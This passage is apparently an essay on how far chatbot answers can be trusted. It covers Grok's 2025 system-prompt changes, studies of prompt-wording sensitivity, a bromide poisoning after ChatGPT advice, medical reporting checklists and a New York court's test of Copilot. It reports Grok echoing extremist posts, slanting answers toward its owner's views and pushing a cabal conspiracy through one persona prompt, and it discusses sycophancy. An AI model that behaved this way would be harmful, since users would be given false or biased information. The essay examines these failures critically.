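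Putting a date on a claim about Saturn's moons shows the reader how old the count is, though not how many moons astronomers know of today. How much the age of an answer matters depends on the subject. An earthquake's death toll can be out of date the same day. By Shekelle and colleagues' estimate, a clinical guideline from last year is probably still valid, but one from six years ago has about an even chance of being outdated.

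The date given with an answer must also be the date of the evidence. A model could combine today's date, taken from the system prompt, with a figure from its weights and write "As of December 2026, Saturn has 274 confirmed moons." That sentence looks more careful than "274" alone, but it is false. It would have been true to write "274 as of January 2026, when my training data ends."

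## Grok's hidden instructions and the wording of the question

The system prompt that gives a model today's date may also contain instructions about which sources to distrust, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes. Some of the best public evidence of how such changes affect answers comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

### The prompt changes of February, May and July 2025

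In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, then asked to see its reasoning. Grok's reply mentioned an instruction to ignore every source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an xAI engineer said an employee had added the instruction because they thought it would help. The company removed it after users pointed it out.

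At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Users who asked about baseball, animals or taxes now got replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. One user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer that didn't mention baseball. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised, bypassed the usual review, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible or quote the instruction in its statement. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

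Grok also wrote to a user that a "rogue employee" had tampered with its prompts. This added nothing to xAI's statement. A model can't observe what happens inside the company that runs it, so the story either came from recent text, such as that statement, or was made up.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to the published prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported complaints about the new answers in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The same day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

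According to xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July brought some discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the prompt and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was replying to. Willison (2026, in a post archived from 2025) had suspected the two new instructions instead, a natural guess for anyone reading the published prompt.

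Willison found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt fully explained Grok's behaviour, since a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the revived lines triggered behaviour that xAI's training had failed to rule out. The company's experiments don't settle this, because they compared prompts and not models. Either way, readers got different answers from one day to the next because the prompt had changed.

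### Forty-one questions under successive prompts

A gradual shift in answers to ordinary political questions is harder to notice than "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the New York Times measured one. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through the programming interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. This method requires the old prompts, but it avoids a problem with comparing old posts on X. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so posts from before and after that date may come from different models as well as different prompts.

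One of the Times's questions was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered the Times's question that data and analysis suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents.

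By 11 July the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) also quotes the finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, the first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days.

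Those proportions are weak evidence by themselves. If 22 answers moved right, 14 moved left and five did not change, and each of the 36 moves were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the direction depended on the subject and the reporters examined thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), so they were not relying on one random draw per question. The best reason to think that most of the slant came from the prompt is a comparison with a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. When the Times put the questions to that version, its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

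Grok's answers sometimes changed within hours of a complaint from Musk, its owner. WUSF reports that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", which is Musk's own view. No measurement could show either answer to be correct, but a user who asked only once would not have known that Musk had just intervened.

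### Which companies publish their prompts

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The Times's results from 2025 can't show how that model answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the company fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July 2026 and received a failing grade.

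In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight companies disclose. Its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none. xAI's GitHub page listed prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. But in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. Either he did not count xAI, or the prompts it published no longer met his standard.

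Even Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. Developers who write their own system prompt may not see everything either. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface, and it returned the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. So OpenAI was apparently supplying text of its own that his instructions did not replace. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks the companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so they don't help a user who wants to know why an answer changed.

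Some hidden instructions directly conflict with accuracy. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its characters, including one that told the character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

Other hidden instructions make answers more accurate. In June 2026 the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks. Claude Opus 5's training data ends before the suspension, so the model might have denied it if it had relied on training alone. Anthropic put the dates in the hidden system prompt and instructed the model to confirm the suspension if asked and to check for newer information where possible.

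### The wording of the question

Users supply the rest of the text that a model continues, and they may not notice which parts of it affect the answer. Soon after its release, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025) on 15 July, the model reasoned when asked what it thought that an AI has no opinions, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The Decoder reported that a question beginning "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" got a more detailed answer, with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against. Many people would use the two phrases interchangeably. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that required independent analysis.

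For factual questions, Jacomy and Borra (2024) measured the effect of wording in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people in 32 slightly different ways, for example by replacing "date" with "day" or moving the instruction about the format to the end. They turned the randomness down as far as each model allowed. Their measure of consistency is the chance that two answers picked at random from the 32 are the same. If the different answers have shares *s*₁, *s*₂, … of the total, it is

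*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + ….

If 24 of 32 wordings produced one date and the other eight produced another, *H* would be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. The July 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most consistent model, averaging 70.5 per cent.

GPT-4 gave the correct date in 54.4 per cent of its answers, but when all 32 wordings produced the same date, that date was correct 90.8 per cent of the time. Agreement between differently worded questions was therefore evidence that a date was correct. Part of the improvement must arise because the models were more consistent about famous people, whose dates appear in more of the training text. This does not hold for every model. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave one date for all 32 wordings for 20 people, and was right about only one of them.

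Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. When Jacomy and Borra compared the full text of the answers, consistency averaged only 35.9 per cent across all the models, because the models added different remarks to the same date. Comparing only the extracted dates raised the GPT models' scores.

Newer models also did better in this experiment. An older GPT-3 model reached 80 per cent consistency only for people whose Wikipedia page had about a million views over five years, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached it at about 100,000 views. All of these models are now old, so the figures do not describe current ones. It is less clear whether progress has continued. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites two studies, from 2024 and 2026, in which sensitivity to the format of a prompt seemed not to depend on the size or family of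 the model.

### Irrelevant details

The best-known evidence that trivial changes to a question reduce language models' accuracy is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions. When they added a clause with an irrelevant number, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent, and some models' accuracy fell far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

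Długosz and colleagues repeated the first test, on names and numbers, with 20 of the open models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the original paper had denied, and after adjusting for this difference, the change was no longer significant in half of those cases. With only 100 original problems, a real but small drop could easily fail to reach significance. Even so, the result means the drop can't be treated as a proven weakness of all these models.

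In March 2026, other researchers reran the test with irrelevant clauses. Apple had not released those questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses in the same style. They tested Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

Many of the added clauses, however, could be read as relevant. One problem asked for a basketball player's points and added that officials had later reclassified three of his baskets as two-pointers. A careful pupil might subtract three points. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, pick out the clauses that made no difference to the answer, such as a bulk discount on a larger quantity than the customer was buying, and it kept 117. On those questions the models' scores fell by between zero and two points, and none of the drops was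 distinguishable from zero.

A test of 117 questions can't rule out a loss of a few points, but it would have detected a loss of 32. A more serious doubt is that a language model did the filtering and may have discarded exactly the clauses that confuse language models. However, when a second model kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Since this was also true for the GPT-4o version from 2024, most of the original drop probably came from the questions rather than from a weakness that later models have overcome.

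### When a different answer is a better one

People who write an extra detail into a question usually mean it to count. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples in which the right answer depends on who is asking. Someone who has mentioned living in Ohio and asks about "state senators" wants to hear about Ohio's. Eating with the left hand is generally acceptable but impolite in India. A security professional should get different advice on choosing a password from an elderly person with one email account. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer to these questions would be more like a calculator but less useful.

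These answers differ in what is relevant to say, but they don't contradict each other. One can check this by writing the missing circumstance into the question. "Is it polite to eat with the left hand in India?" has the same answer whoever asks it. "How many confirmed moons does Saturn have today?" needs no added detail about the asker, so if a chatbot tells one person 274 and another 293 on the same day, at least one of those answers is false.

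The same check works for the circumstances users are least likely to notice. Someone who writes in Hindi is more likely to eat in India, so the language may properly affect the advice about hands, but it shouldn't affect an answer about Saturn. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. A stored note about Ohio can improve an answer about senators, but a user who has forgotten mentioning Ohio won't know why a friend got a different answer.

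A stated opinion is more dangerous. Clark and colleagues warn that adapting to the user can turn into sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept a user's mistaken claims to be agreeable. If someone writes "I'm fairly sure Saturn has 146 moons" and the chatbot agrees, the opinion has changed what the chatbot presents as true. The user then becomes more confident, even though the chatbot has only repeated their belief.

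A system prompt can also affect the relevance of a model's answers without affecting their accuracy. For example, OpenAI's instructions for its coding assistant Codex told it not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the question. Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 were also mainly a failure of relevance. Its answer about the pitcher's pay reported that South African courts had called the claim of genocide "imagined", but it didn't answer the question.

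Grok's answers about political violence are harder to classify. Its claims that right-wing violence is deadlier and that the left is associated with more incidents could both be true, because one is about deaths and the other about how often incidents occur. Each answers a question about which side has been "more violent", and readers who see only one will probably draw the opposite conclusion from those who see only the other. Similarly, the February 2025 instruction only told Grok which sources to leave out, but those were the ones that named Musk and Trump, so it could change the answer to the question of who spread the most misinformation.

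## A bromide poisoning and what medical journals ask authors to report

An incomplete answer to a medical question can cause physical harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromism, or bromide poisoning. Doctors saw it often in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide. It may have contributed to as many as 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions at that time.

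### The case

The man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment.

His first blood test contained a clue. Doctors often calculate the anion gap, which is the concentration of sodium minus those of chloride and bicarbonate. His was

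141 − (126 + 36) = −21.

The gap is normally positive, because blood also contains negative ions that the formula leaves out. The chloride reading of 126, far above the normal maximum of 108, was false because the hospital used a common type of analyser that overstates chloride when the blood contains a lot of bromide. The doctors knew about this error, so the false reading helped them find the cause. A separate test measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

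As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt is bad for health, but could find advice only on cutting down sodium and nothing on chloride. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He had read in his exchange with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and he bought sodium bromide online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after he left.

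### What the doctors could not recover

The doctors never saw the conversation and accepted that they would never know for certain what the man had read. From the timing, they inferred that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, and its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, though they presumed a medical professional would have asked.

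This makes the man's account more believable, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him. The only direct evidence of that is his memory, and he was recovering from psychosis. He may have used the other model, worded his question differently or mentioned food, and his earlier messages and chance would also have affected the reply. Eichenberger and colleagues don't give the exact wording of their own question, when they asked it or how many times. ChatGPT may have warned the man, or it may have recommended bromide as a seasoning. The doctors thought the answer had probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning.

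If he had saved the conversation, the doctors could have read the answer. If they had also known the exact model version, and OpenAI had not retired it, they could have asked it the same question many times to see how often it left out a warning.

OpenAI responded to the case by pointing to its terms. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, these state that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users should not rely on the output as their only source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that OpenAI was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, so the case doesn't show how current ones would answer.

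### When bromide can replace chloride

Bromide and chloride are ions of closely related elements, and one can replace the other for some chemical purposes. Doctors once recommended the swap in food. *Bromide of Sodium*, a note from 1871, reports that Meredith Clymer of New York prescribed the compound for epilepsy. It tasted so much like common salt that patients could take it on bread, butter or eggs. Clymer usually gave 20 grains three times a day, or about 3.9 grams daily.

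Some doctors of the time objected to treating related salts as interchangeable. In an 1890 note, *Sodium versus Potassium Salts*, a Dr Laborde protested that bromides and iodides differ in their effects almost as much as chlorides differ from either.

Replacing all of one's salt with bromide is especially dangerous because bromide has a stronger effect when a person eats less chloride. *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy* explains that bromide takes the place of chloride in the fluid around the body's cells and reportedly disturbs transport across cell membranes in the nervous system. Doctors who treated epilepsy with bromide saw the stronger effect in patients who ate less table salt. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) recommended such a diet because it allowed doctors to halve the dose. The man in the case report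 went further and tried to give up chloride altogether while eating bromide every day. Bromism is treated with intravenous saline, a solution of sodium chloride.

"Bromide can replace chloride" may therefore be true of cleaning, and doctors once accepted the replacement as a treatment for epilepsy. The statement is also true of the human body, where the replacement causes the poisoning. As with the question about eating with the left hand, adding the missing circumstance to the question solves the problem. The answer to "Can I use sodium bromide instead of salt in my food every day?" is clearly no. A test of factual accuracy might have marked the shorter statement correct, although a reader could take it as advice about food.

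### Three checklists for studies of chatbots

Researchers who publish tests of medical chatbots often leave out the same details that the doctors in the bromism case lacked. Medical journals try to prevent these omissions with reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what authors must state in a paper. Since 2024, three groups have written guidelines for studies of language models.

Five researchers from radiology departments in South Korea and the United States wrote MI-CLEAR-LLM, a list of the minimum that studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare should report. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2024) set out six items and announced that the Korean Journal of Radiology would ask authors or reviewers to use them. An update with the same title (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) expanded the list to eight categories.

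One item is how the researchers combined repeated answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and the researchers ask each question three times. The expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, if they count a question as correct when at least one answer is right, but 50 per cent if they take the majority answer, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the score. The exact wording of the prompt matters too. In one study, a model's output changed substantially when researchers asked it to "determine" instead of "calculate" a patient's LI-RADS category, a grade that radiologists use for liver findings.

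TRIPOD-LLM has a broader scope, covering studies that build or adapt models as well as those that test them. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, January 2025) extends an older checklist for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, but only 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every study.

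CHART covers studies in which researchers ask chatbots for health advice or summaries of medical evidence and then judge the answers. The CHART Collaborative, whose first-named member is Bright Huo of McMaster University in Canada, published it as *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). After 531 people rated possible items, a panel of 48 settled the final list of 12 items and 39 subitems. Six journals published CHART simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such guidelines. It appeared on 1 August 2025, four days before the bromism report.

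The three guidelines overlap, but each leaves out something that another includes:

| | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025 update) | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, developer and version, ideally the minor version | Name, version and last date of training | Name, version and date of release or last update |
| Date of use | Required for proprietary models | Required for closed models | Day, month and year, with city and country |
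| Prompts | Exact text of representative prompts, and all of them if feasible | How the authors designed and selected them | The study's prompts and how the authors developed them |
| Settings | Temperature and similar settings; system prompt and memory if known | Seed, temperature and similar settings, where relevant | No item for temperature; route of access required |
| Repeat runs | Number of attempts, how the authors combined them, and how well they agreed | Consistency of outputs | Any evaluation of reproducibility |
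| Test data | Any overlap with data used to train or adapt the model | Sources, with dates of the oldest and newest text | Standard for a correct answer, and where to find the data |

Test data matter because the questions may have been in the model's training data. If an exam and its answers were online before the training cutoff, a high score may partly reflect memorized answers, and the model could do worse on a new patient.

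A study can satisfy a checklist by admitting a gap, so a complete checklist doesn't make a study good. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* reports a test in Tianjin in July 2026 that followed CHART. The researchers collected one response per question from each chatbot and said they had not assessed whether repeated answers would agree. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust the scores, but they still don't know how much the answers vary.

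### How well published studies comply

Reporting was poor before the guidelines appeared. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice and found that only 54 (39.4 per cent) gave the date on which the researchers questioned the model.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6 per cent gave the exact version and 35.8 per cent the date of use. Full prompts appeared in 41.1 per cent, the number of attempts in 22.8 per cent, and temperature or a similar setting in 16.7 per cent. Of the 51 studies that repeated their questions, 28 analysed how well the answers agreed. Reporting was little better in top medical journals, where only 15.1 per cent of studies adequately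 reported how they had handled random variation, according to an analysis cited in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*.

Suh and colleagues also compared studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online on 25 July 2024. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6 to 30.3 per cent, while more studies gave only examples. Reporting of versions, dates and settings did not change significantly. The later group covers only five months, and many of the researchers had probably finished their experiments before any checklist existed, so the comparison doesn't show that the guidelines failed.

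More recent evidence is limited. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review from July 2026, found only eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, two gave the model's settings, and one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. Meanwhile, the number of guidelines has grown. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) added another with 44 items in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

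### A disclosure record for one question

The guidelines apply to studies, but most of their items would also help somebody judge a single answer. Suppose a user asks, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I use a salt substitute made of potassium chloride?" A good answer would advise asking a doctor or pharmacist first, because the drug and the substitute can both raise the level of potassium in the blood, sometimes dangerously. All the entries in this record are invented:

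| Field | Entry | What it lets a reader do | Can an ordinary user obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | ExampleChat, running example-4-2026-09-15 | Ask the same model again while it is available | Often only the product name |
| Date and place | 3 December 2026, Leeds | Find out which updates and medical advice were current | Yes |
| Access | Website, free account, web search on | Judge whether hidden instructions or stored notes may have affected the answer | Yes |
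| Training cutoff | June 2026 | Look for newer evidence | Only if the company publishes it |
| System prompt and memory | Prompt unpublished; memory held the note "vegetarian" | See what else the model received | Prompt usually not; memory sometimes |
| Conversation | Full text, including earlier messages | Check what the chatbot told the user and what the user left out | Yes, by saving it |
| Settings | Temperature not shown; reasoning on | Repeat the question under the same conditions | Mostly not |
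| Sources | Two linked pages, with saved copies | Check the claims against the pages | Links, but not always everything the model read |
| Repeat runs | Ten new conversations with memory off; all ten warned about potassium | Estimate how much the answer depends on chance | Yes, with some patience |
| Test results | 40 unpublished questions on salt and blood-pressure drugs; pharmacists judged 37 answers correct | Estimate reliability on this kind of question | Only if somebody has run and published such a test |

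Ten matching answers are limited evidence that a model answers consistently. A model that left out the warning in one conversation in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including it in all ten. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take 29 runs. Repeat runs also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, so the record includes test results.

Ordinary users often can't find out a model's version, hidden instructions or settings. Park and colleagues give the example of a chat website that advertises "gpt-4o" but may be running any of three dated snapshots. Recording the date helps because someone with access to the company's logs could use it to look up those details.

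Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the programming interface, where they can choose the snapshot and the temperature. Park and colleagues recommend this for standalone medical questions, since earlier messages don't affect the answer unless the researcher includes them. But patients mostly use the website, with its hidden prompt and stored notes, so the answers they get may differ from those in the study. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, therefore tested the products on their public websites, as configured at the time. Such results may not hold after an update, and *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* warns against treating its findings as permanent rankings of the underlying models.

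### How much record-keeping to expect

One objection to keeping these records is that people won't fill in ten fields to ask a chatbot about salt. Most of the radiology researchers in Suh and colleagues' review left out the version and the date, even though documenting methods is part of their job. People don't keep such records when they ask a pharmacist, either. Requiring a record for every answer would take away the speed that makes chatbots useful, and most of the records would describe harmless questions and never be looked at again.

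People should keep more detailed records when more is at stake. Someone curious about Saturn's moons needs no record. Before changing a diet or a medicine, a user can take a few minutes to save the conversation, note the date and the product name, and show the answer to a pharmacist. Researchers whose results may influence the care of thousands of patients should report every item they can, and anyone who relies on a chatbot's answer in court should expect similar demands. The guidelines already make some allowance for the work involved. Gallifant and colleagues vary their requirements by type of study and let authors state that a developer has not released some information, and Park and colleagues ask for the more laborious items only "if feasible".

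But users may misjudge the stakes. The man with bromism thought he was making a healthy change to his diet, so he would probably have kept no record under this rule. A record would not have protected him unless he had shown it to someone who knew about bromide. Whether disclosure can ever turn an answer into knowledge is a separate question.

A chatbot could attach the version, date, system prompt and settings to every saved conversation without any work by the user, because the operator's computers already have this information when they produce an answer. Companies that keep their system prompts secret could store a code identifying the prompt, which would at least show whether it had changed between two answers. Full conversations about health are private, so the user should decide who sees them.

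## A chatbot's sum in a New York court and the draft US rule on AI evidence

In court, someone other than the user has to decide whether to rely on a chatbot's answer. Charles Ranson, an expert witness in a New York inheritance dispute, testified in 2024 that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot. He could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it arrives at an answer.

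*In re Weber* (2024), decided by the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, concerned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. After Michael Weber died in 2003, the house passed into a trust for his son Owen. Michael's sister Susan, the trustee, kept it until January 2022, when the trust sold it for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Ranson, assumed that a sale at the end of 2004 would have left $250,000 after costs. He then estimated how that sum would have grown in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, which holds both shares and bonds.

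The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in that fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. It gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, Copilot answered the same question with $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

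Schopf kept a better record than Ranson, since the decision gives the exact question and the number of runs. It doesn't give the date of the test or the version of Copilot, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model. It also leaves out Ranson's own total, so readers can't compare it with Copilot's.

### The multiplication and the returns

To find what an investment of *P* dollars has grown to, one multiplies it by the growth in each period:

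*V* = *P* × (1 + *r*₁) × (1 + *r*₂) × … × (1 + *r*ₙ),

where *r*₁ is the fund's return in the first period, *r*₂ its return in the second, and so on. A calculator can do the multiplication, but somebody has to look up the returns, which are facts about what markets did. In 2024 all these returns lay in the past, so the correct answer could not have changed between one court computer and the next. The three answers differed because of something in how Copilot produced them, such as sampling or a search that found different pages.

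The average annual return that each answer implies is

*r* = (*V*/*P*)^(1/*t*) − 1,

where *t* is the length of the investment in years, here 16 years and one month. The three answers imply returns of about 8.64, 8.65 and 8.66 per cent. Over such a long period, an extra hundredth of a percentage point a year adds about $1,400 to the total. Copilot may therefore have multiplied correctly each time with slightly different returns, or it may have used the same returns and made a slip in the multiplication. The totals alone don't show which.

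Schopf's question also left several things open. The total depends on whether the investor reinvests the fund's dividends, and nobody testified about whether Copilot had allowed for fund fees or taxes. The starting date was wrong too, because the court found that the trust had no authority over the house until 25 January 2008. Ranson's damages report also left out the money the trust received when it did sell the house. The table uses an invented fee and tax effect to show how much such choices could matter if the fund had returned 8.65 per cent every year.

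| Change to the calculation | Effect on a total of about $949,000 |
|---|---|
| Asking Copilot again | Up to about $2,800 |
| Deducting a fee of 0.2 per cent a year | About $30,000 less |
| Allowing for taxes that cut the return by half a point a year | About $68,000 less |
| Starting on 25 January 2008 with the same $250,000 | About $213,000 less |
| Subtracting the 2022 sale price, before costs | $485,000 less |

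The differences between Copilot's answers are by far the smallest effect in the table, and they were the only problem that repeating the question could reveal. If Copilot had given $949,070.97 on all three computers, the starting date would still have been wrong and the sale price would still have been missing.

The choice of fund was also open to question, and a calculator could not have settled it. Schopf called the choice "entirely speculative" because it assumed that Susan Weber would have picked that fund. He thought the funds in which the trust's other money was already invested would have made a better comparison.

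### Whether anyone could know "about $950,000"

At most one of Copilot's three answers can be correct to the cent, but all three round to $950,000 to the nearest $10,000. A person who took away only the rounded figure would have formed the same belief whichever of the three computers they used.

That makes the rounded belief stable, but it could still be false. Copilot's answers in the three runs agreed to within about 0.3 per cent, which is not evidence that the fund returned 8.65 per cent a year. If Copilot had overlooked the same fee every time, its answers would still have agreed, and all of them would have been too high.

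If somebody multiplied the fund's published returns and got $949,600, the belief "about $950,000" would be true. It would probably also be safe, since asking again would have led to the same belief, whereas anyone who believed an exact figure from Copilot would have been wrong. Whether the rounded belief was well founded before that check depends on how often Copilot gets such questions roughly right, and the court had no evidence about that. So a rounded answer could amount to knowledge where an exact one could not, but rounding doesn't show that Copilot is reliable.

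The answers disagree again when rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, becoming $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. Even rounding to the nearest $10,000 can separate two close answers, such as $944,900 and $945,100, which become $940,000 and $950,000. A range, such as $945,000 to $955,000, would avoid this, and the person relying on the answer should decide how wide a range is acceptable before seeing how far the answers vary.

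Ranson said he had used Copilot for a cross-check, which needs less precision than a final figure. If he had calculated a total in a spreadsheet and Copilot's answer had been within a few thousand dollars of it, the agreement would have been modest evidence that he had not misplaced a decimal point, but it could not have shown that he had chosen the right dates.

### Disclosure and a Frye hearing

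Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It answered "You bet" to the second question, but each time it also recommended checking or a second opinion. Schopf took this as a sign that its developers recognize the need for human supervision. In his blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the exchange "a bit of a parlor trick". The objection is fair, because a model's description of its own accuracy is more generated text, and even a claim that its sums were always right would have given the court no more reason to believe them.

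The rest of Schopf's reasoning relied on better evidence. Under the Frye standard, named after a 1923 federal case, New York courts admit scientific and expert evidence only if experts in the field generally accept the method behind it. A judge decides whether a method meets this standard at a Frye hearing. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept the use of Copilot for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that confirmed this. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court allowed evidence from AI-assisted DNA software in 2022. The trial court in that case had held a full Frye hearing, with expert testimony on the software's mathematics and peer-reviewed articles about it.

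Schopf held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they introduce AI-generated evidence, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing before a court admits it. The judge decides how extensive the hearing should be and can hold it before the trial or when a party offers the evidence.

The outcome of the case did not depend on this ruling. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations because of the starting date, the missing sale proceeds and other faults. For example, Ranson had admitted that he skipped the industry's standard analysis, which would have meant going through about 216 investment statements, because it cost too much. Schopf dismissed Owen Weber's objections and approved the trustee's accounts.

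The ruling defines AI very broadly, to include machine learning, language processing and "any other computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence". People use intelligence to multiply in their heads, so a literal reader could include a pocket calculator. Nobody would hold a hearing on whether mathematicians generally accept a calculator's method of multiplying, but the definition gives no reason to treat a calculator differently.

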